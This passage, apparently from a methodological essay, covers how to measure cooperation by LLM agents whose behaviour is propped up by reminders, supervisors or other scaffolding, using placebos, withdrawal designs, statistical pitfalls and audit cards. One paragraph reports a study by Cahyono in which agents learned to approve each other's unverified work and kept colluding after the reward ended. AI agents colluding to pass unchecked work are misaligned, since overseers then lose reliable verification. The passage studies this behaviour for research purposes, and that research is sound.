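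Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say the question is still open. Gringras found that some scaffolds barely changed average safety scores, which is evidence against their argument, although those agents were still answering separate questions. The argument does cast doubt on using personality questions, as Chang and colleagues did, to predict how reminders will affect actual cooperation. It doesn't show that any one scaffold reveals the model's real disposition, since results may also fail to carry over from one scaffold to another.

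### The setup view

Even for a bare prompt, someone has to choose the format, the wording and the position in the context window. The bullet-list experiment by Ye and colleagues showed how much such choices can matter even without a stabilizer. On the setup view, the "unassisted" rate also comes from a particular setup, so there is no more reason to treat it as the model's own than the rate in any other setup.

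Some philosophers treat ordinary objects in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck, but say it is disposed to break when struck without the packing. Another example in the entry is a key that is disposed to open a certain front door. If the owner changes the lock, the key seems to lose this disposition, though the key itself has not changed.

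Models do carry some tendencies from one setup to another, which is a problem for this view. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest safety score in all four of Gringras's conditions, and the towns in *Emergence World* turned out very differently although they all used the same scaffold. Models can have different dispositions even if those dispositions only show in a particular setup, just as glass is more fragile than rubber even though it has to be struck in a particular way to break.

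A defender of the setup view can reply that a model has a pattern of responses to different setups, and that no single rate counts as its own. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account of dispositions, also described in the encyclopedia entry, offers a way to compare such patterns. On their account, one object is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the possible cases in which something strikes it. Likewise, one model is more cooperative than another if it would cooperate in a larger proportion of the relevant cases.

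Deciding how much each case counts is the hard part. Suppose model A cooperates 90% of the time with reminders and 30% without, while model B cooperates 60% of the time in both setups. If w is the share of relevant cases that include reminders:

A's overall rate = 30% + 60% × w

B's overall rate = 60%

Model A is more cooperative than model B only if reminders are present in more than half of the relevant cases. Two researchers who agree on every measurement could therefore rank the models differently if they assume reminders are present at different rates.

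Lewis suspected that some disputes about masks were only a matter of "book-keeping". One person says that a poison kills but an antidote masks this, while another says that the poison kills if taken without the antidote. The interference and setup views can differ in the same way. "Disposed to cooperate, but masked by drift" and "disposed to cooperate while the rules are recent" may predict the same behavior in every run. The wording matters mainly when someone drops the condition and simply calls the model cooperative.

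### The deployment view

Handfield and Bird give another example that fits agents especially well. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down. Engineers hang boron rods above it, and a fail-safe drops them into the pile if radiation rises. The uranium alone is still disposed to melt down. The uranium and the raised rods together are also disposed to melt down, although they would lose this disposition when the rods fell. The uranium, rods and fail-safe together are not disposed to melt down, as long as the fail-safe works.

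A question about whether an agent would melt down should specify whether "agent" means the model alone or the model with its stabilizers. On the deployment view, the public needs to know how the model behaves with its stabilizers in place. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's main recommendation, to test agents in realistic scenarios, supports this view. Akkil and colleagues also argue, in places, for studying the whole system.

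But a model is rarely deployed in just one system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out, in their discussion of training, that a model available to outside developers can end up in many different scaffolds, most of which its maker doesn't control. A cooperation rate measured in one product is weak evidence about the others. Stabilizers can also fail, so it is important to know how the model behaves without them.

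Under the deployment view, researchers can include these cases by testing several scaffolds and counting failures as part of normal use. Suppose an agent cooperates 85% of the time with its reminders and 40% when they fail to load, which happens in 1 run in 20. Its average rate in use is then 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 83%. That average is accurate for the product, but it barely reflects the 40% rate when reminders fail. Finding that rate requires measuring the agent without its stabilizer, so even a study of deployed systems needs some information about the model on its own.

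### What each view predicts when the stabilizer goes away

Suppose an agent has been cooperating 85% of the time with a stabilizer, and the researchers then remove it:

| View | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Interference | Cooperation falls only as drift or confusion returns. If the removal comes early in the run, before either has built up, little changes at first. |
| Substitution | Cooperation soon falls, even early in the run, because the stabilizer was producing it. |
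| Setup | Cooperation moves to whatever level the new setup produces, which may be higher or lower. Neither level is the model's own. |
| Deployment | The old rate no longer applies, and the new system needs its own test. The change matters if users might meet the agent without the stabilizer. |

The predictions of the interference and substitution views therefore differ most clearly for early rounds. Late in a run, cooperation could fall quickly under either view, because the history is already long and confusion may return as soon as the reminders stop.

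A slow decline doesn't prove the interference view either, because the history still contains the cooperation that the stabilizer produced. In the supervisor example, each agent's chance of cooperating is 15% plus half its partner's latest cooperation rate. With the supervisor, 90% of final moves are cooperative. After it leaves, the cooperation rate falls to 60% in the next round, then 45%, then 37.5%, and gradually approaches 30%. The agents follow the same rule throughout, even though the decline looks like drift.

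With some strategies, cooperation may not fall at all after the intervention ends. Two agents playing tit-for-tat will keep defecting if both defected in the last round. If a supervisor changes both moves to cooperation once, they will cooperate for the rest of the game. Their disposition to copy each other's last move is the same before and after the supervisor steps in.

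## How can a study separate the model's behavior from the stabilizer's effect?

Comparing cooperation rates with and without a stabilizer shows how large its effect is but not what causes it. A reminder, for example, makes the prompt longer and puts new text just before the decision, and either change could affect behavior regardless of the reminder's content. Other designs can separate these causes, but the comparison can still be biased if the stabilizer responds to the behavior being measured or if researchers discard failed runs.

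### Runs without the stabilizer, and placebos

*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received their core instruction only at the start with agents that were reminded of it at every step. The agents invested in a simulated stock market for 200 trading days. Each played a cautious, balanced or aggressive investor, who was supposed to hold 100%, 50% or 20% of the portfolio in cash, respectively, when prices were flat.

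In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a third group received a placebo, a legal notice of the same length in the same position. This table shows each group's average distance from its cash target, on a scale from 0 to 1, over five runs:

| Character | No reminder | Placebo | Real reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.730 |
| Balanced | 0.409 | 0.454 | 0.394 |
| Aggressive | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.300 |

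The reminder cut the cautious investor's distance from its target by 0.173 compared with no reminder and by 0.220 compared with the placebo. The second figure is the better estimate of the wording's effect, because both groups had extra text in the same place. But the reminder moved the aggressive investor further from its target. When the researchers pooled the three characters, these opposite effects canceled out and the reminder seemed to do nothing.

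The placebo was not entirely neutral because it described the task as a research simulation and the portfolio as hypothetical, which could change how seriously an agent takes its choices. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a safer placebo might restate the required answer format. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar placebo, an instruction to consider both groups in the task and give a clear, properly formatted answer.

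A placebo can also imitate the treatment more closely. In *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025), simulated people in the control group received a "cognitive toolkit" that only told them to describe their feelings, without looking for solutions. For interventions that remove history, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length, so prompt length could not explain a change in behavior.

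Even a good placebo doesn't show that a reminder works by correcting drift. Safder and colleagues argue that instructions lose influence as market data accumulates, but their formula for the agent's choice contains only the system prompt and the current day's data. If that is the whole prompt, the agent had no growing history, and the reminders only added emphasis. Comparing early and late rounds would help, since an effect already present in the first round can't come from correcting drift.

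### Opposite content and different doses

A reminder with opposite content tests whether agents are following what the text says. Suppose an agent cooperates 60% of the time without reminders. One reminder says that lasting cooperation pays best, and cooperation rises to 80%. Another says that defecting pays more in the current round, and cooperation falls to 50%. If the two messages are equally strong, their effects separate like this:

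effect of any reminder = (20 − 10)/2 = +5 points

effect of the message = (20 + 10)/2 = 15 points in either direction

If both reminders had raised cooperation to 80%, their content would not have mattered. Perhaps any mention of the game helps the agent keep track of it.

Researchers can also vary the stabilizer's dose, such as the number of reminders, the length of the history window or the strength of a steering vector. Safder and colleagues varied how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw its reminder and used a classifier to estimate how well its written reasons matched its character. For the aggressive investor, the match was 49.5% without reminders, about 59% with a reminder every 100, 25 or 5 days, and 93.5% with one every day. Two reminders in a run did about as much as 40, so extrapolating linearly from the lower doses would have badly underestimated the effect of daily reminders.

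Each dose had only three runs, and the classifier measured what the agent wrote. The daily reminders made the agent sound more like an aggressive investor but also moved its cash holdings further from the target. A cooperation study should likewise measure how each dose affects the agent's moves.

### Withdrawal midway

In a withdrawal design, researchers stop using the stabilizer partway through a run. In the cleanest version, they save the history at, say, round 250 and continue it twice, once with the stabilizer and once without. Both continuations have the same past, so a consistent difference between them across many saved histories must come from the withdrawal.

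Cahyono used saved histories in this way to study agents that had learned to approve each other's unverified work. After telling GPT-6-Luna agents that the reward for approvals had stopped, Cahyono continued the same 15 histories with and without the part of the system prompt that asked the agents to maximize reward. The collusion did not depend on keeping that instruction in the prompt. Without the continuations that removed it, a reader could reasonably have blamed the instruction for the agents' persistence.

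A third continuation could test whether the cooperative record left by a stabilizer sustains cooperation. Researchers would remove the stabilizer and also replace that record with rounds from an unassisted run. If cooperation then dropped, the record was probably sustaining it.

### When a stabilizer reverses a ranking

Suppose researchers test two models with and without reminders:

| Model | No reminders | Reminders | Effect |
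|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| B | 70% | 75% | +5 points |

Model B is 30 points more cooperative than model A without reminders, but A is 5 points more cooperative than B with them. The reminders' effects on the two models differ by 35 points, so the gap between the models shifts by the same amount. A study that used reminders in every run would report that A is slightly more cooperative and could not detect that the order reverses without them.

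Giving every model the same scaffold makes a comparison fair only if the scaffold biases each model's score equally. Suppose the target is unassisted behavior, where A scores 40% and B scores 70%. If reminders add 20 points to both, A scores 60% and B scores 90%, so the gap is still 30 points. With the unequal biases in the table, the gap changes. Equal biases may not be possible, since B starts at 70% and can't gain 40 points.

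Measuring the difference between two effects also takes many runs. If cooperation varies between runs with a standard deviation of 35 points, then with 30 runs in each of the four conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the 35-point difference is about 10 to 60 points. With five runs in each, it is about −26 to 96, which includes zero, so researchers could not tell whether the effects differ.

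The same design can cross two stabilizers instead of two models. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks, did this with two additions to the scaffold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one setup, each addition alone raised task success by about 58 points, but both together raised it by only about 56. Researchers who added one and then the other would have attributed the whole gain to whichever they added first.

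Each added stabilizer doubles the number of combinations to test. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components. With five stabilizers, two models and 30 runs per condition, a full test takes 1,920 runs. Testing no stabilizers, each one alone and all five together takes 420. The smaller test would show whether the separate effects add up to the combined one, but not which stabilizers interfere with each other.

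### Three statistical traps

Some scaffolds intervene only when behavior has changed, so the measured behavior determines how many interventions an agent receives. Leins and colleagues found that their drift-triggered short reminder typically appeared five times per conversation, the full description four times and the monitor's instruction three times. They warn against concluding from these counts that the monitor was more efficient, because a successful correction makes the next one less likely. Similarly, the runs with the most reminders in a cooperation study may have the lowest cooperation rates even if the reminders help.

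A useless reminder can also look effective. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of cooperating in each round, and the scaffold sends a reminder whenever the agent has cooperated in four or fewer of the last ten rounds. By chance, about one in six ten-round blocks will meet that condition. The average cooperation rate in those blocks is 36%, and in the next ten rounds it returns to 60%, an apparent gain of 24 percentage points. To separate the reminder's effect from this recovery, the scaffold can send the reminder in a random half of the cases that trigger it. The other half will recover by chance too, so any difference between the two halves comes from the reminder.

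Discarding incoherent runs can make a stabilizer appear to change an agent's choices when it doesn't. Suppose 60 of 100 runs go smoothly and have a cooperation rate of 80%. The other 40 involve conflict, have a cooperation rate of 30%, and become incoherent unless the agent gets reminders. The reminders keep the agent coherent but change none of its choices. If researchers discard incoherent runs, they will report 80% cooperation without reminders and 60% with them, and conclude that reminders reduce cooperation by 20 points.

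*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* limited this problem by comparing the same conversations under every version of the history, which kept the groups matched. The findings apply only to conversations that stayed usable throughout, which were 264 of the 300 chosen in advance.

Even when a study keeps every reply, its scoring can bias the results by treating failures as choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Ye and colleagues, the software counted unreadable replies as defections. Suppose an agent cooperates in 70% of its readable replies, but 20% of all its replies are unreadable. Its recorded cooperation rate would be 56%. A reminder about the answer format could raise this to 70% without making the agent any more cooperative. Reporting unreadable replies separately would distinguish better formatting from more cooperation.

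An early defection can affect every later round, so 20 decisions from one run contain much less information than 20 from separate runs. Imagine 30 ten-round games between two agents, in which both players always cooperate in half the games and always defect in the other half, giving a cooperation rate of 50%. If researchers treat the 600 decisions as independent, they will report a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but the correct margin, based on 30 runs, is about 18. Longer games would not reduce the correct margin. Ye and colleagues treat each run as one observation, which avoids this mistake.

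### When a treatment changes who the simulated people are

Many of these experiments ask a model to play a person. In a randomized trial with real people, a treatment can't change who the participants were before it began. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, ICML, 2026) argues that in a simulation, a treatment can change even the participant's background. Suppose a model plays a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. The model may start to play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language about training, or someone less active if the coach speaks more generally.

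The two coaches then appear to differ even if they are equally good. Suppose athletes rate any coach 6 out of 10 and inactive people rate any coach 8. If the model plays an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach and 20% of the time with the other, the technical coach averages 6.4 and the other averages 7.6, a 1.2-point gap that comes entirely from who the model was playing.

In general, each simulated average is:

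average outcome under treatment a = sum over people x of (outcome for x under a) × P(x | description, a)

In a real randomized trial, the last term would be P(x | description), which is the same for every treatment. Lin and colleagues trace the problem to training data in which different kinds of people choose different treatments, so the treatment is a clue about the person.

The researchers use negative control outcomes to detect the problem. These are facts about the simulated person that the treatment should not affect, such as race or citizenship. After the treatment, the researchers ask for these facts in separate branches of the conversation and measure how far the answers differ between treatments. In one experiment, simulated people read a leading statement and then answered a political survey question. In two others, they discussed a book or film with an assistant that was biased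 for or against it. Most tests had 100 simulated people with 30 trials each. The answers differed substantially between treatments across models and datasets.

The remedy is to specify more about the simulated person in advance. The researchers ask the simulated person about another attribute under both treatments, pick one of the answers at random, and add it to the description used in both groups. They repeat the process with the fuller description until the differences are small enough.

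In the survey experiment, adding general facts such as income and education at first made the differences larger for several models, though this eventually reduced them. Questions closely related to the treatment and outcome worked better. In the book and film experiments, the method helped many models but did little for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that the original estimates were biased but doesn't prove that the final ones are right.

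The check depends on how closely the control questions relate to the outcome. Some of the negative controls in the survey experiment were other political questions, and a leading statement might change a real person's answers to those too. But if the controls have too little to do with the outcome, the check can miss a real change in the person.

A stabilizer such as a reminder to "stay fair to your partner" might also lead a model to assume that the partner is a friend. Researchers could check this by asking the model, in a separate branch, who the partner is and what the payoff of each move is. They could then state these facts in every condition. But if the study is about the model's own behavior and assigns it no character, the stabilizer may work by shifting the character the model adopts. Holding that character fixed would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

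A study needs these checks even when its agents behave realistically. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that simulated answers can have the same statistical patterns as human answers and still give a wrong estimate of an intervention's effect.

### An audit card for claims about cooperation

Ye and colleagues propose a Social Simulation Audit Card that links a claim to the tests behind it. The researchers first state the claim and what would count as preserving it, such as a cooperation rate within 10 points of the original. Next, they list the changes to test and decide whether each is relevant to the claim. A relevant change corresponds to a real difference in the situation under study, while an irrelevant one, such as turning prose into bullets, should make no difference. They then record the planned tests before seeing any results,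 report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and choose one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim holds under every change tested, with adequate coverage and precision |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some of the relevant conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | A choice that should be irrelevant substantially changes the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | The tests are too few or too imprecise to decide |

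The format of the character description changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate so much that the researchers judged a claim of stable cooperation to be implementation-sensitive. Reformatting the history changed the rate by 6 points, but they could not say whether that also mattered because they had not set a tolerance.

In the invented example with models A and B, the verdict on "A is more cooperative than B" depends on what the claim is about. If it is about the models in general, it is implementation-sensitive, because adding reminders changes which model ranks higher. If it is about products that may or may not include reminders, it is scope-limited and holds only for products that include them. The card therefore requires researchers to state which claim they are testing, but it doesn't settle what a stabilized agent shows about its model.

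The earlier version of the work, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, answers two objections. The first is that all research methods are sensitive to some of their details, so language models are not special. Ye and colleagues agree that all methods are sensitive, but point out that other fields have standard checks for this. Machine learning researchers test models on data they held back from training, and social scientists rerun analyses under many reasonable choices. Simulations with language models need their own checks because their results can depend on wording and layout in ways that are hard to predict.

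The second objection is cost, especially for small labs. Ye and colleagues reply that the amount of testing should depend on the claim. An exploratory study needs only modest checks, a claim about why something happens needs more, and advice on policy needs the most. Researchers can test the choices most likely to affect their claim and report the ones they left untested.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete because, according to the same paper, nobody can tell which choices matter without testing them. To limit the total number of runs, a study could first try many changes with a few runs each, then retest the changes with the largest effects using more runs. The first pass would still miss some moderate effects, so finding no large differences in it would not justify calling a claim robust.

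### When there is no usable baseline

In a very long run, an agent without a stabilizer may lose track of the game, repeat itself or stop giving readable answers. If it cooperates in 30% of its decisions, defects in 10% and gives no usable answer in the other 60%, its cooperation rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. No published study of cooperation appears to have solved this problem, but several partial solutions exist.

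Researchers can compare agents with and without the stabilizer in early rounds, while the unassisted agents are still coherent, but this doesn't show how large any side effect will be hundreds of rounds later.

Researchers can also save a stabilized run at a late round and remove the stabilizer for the next few decisions, before the agent becomes incoherent again. This works for reminders, steering and supervisors, but not for compaction if the full history no longer fits in the context window. The method measures only the stabilizer's immediate effect, because the stabilizer has already influenced the saved history.

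A study can also compare two stabilizers that should bias cooperation in different directions. For example, a short history window removes old defections from the agent's context, while a log of every defection keeps them there. If an agent cooperates at a similar rate with both, the result probably doesn't depend much on how the scaffold handles old defections. If the rates are far apart, the researchers should report both rather than average them. Comparing two similar stabilizers would be less informative, because a shared bias could produce similar rates.

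If none of this works, the study can still describe how the agent behaves with its stabilizer, but not how cooperative the model would be without one in a run of that length.

### What a paper should report

- The exact text or settings of every stabilizer, including any summary prompt, history window, steering strength and supervisor model.
- When each stabilizer acted, how often it acted in each run, and what triggered it.
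- Cooperation rates with and without the stabilizer for each model, or the reason there is no rate without it.
- Any placebo or alternative stabilizer, and the results with it.
- The number of separate runs, and the uncertainty calculated across runs.
- The number of incoherent runs and unreadable replies in each condition, and how the researchers scored them.
- Proposed and executed moves separately, if a supervisor can overrule the agent.
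- Whether the claim is about the model or about the model with its stabilizers, and which setups the researchers did not test.
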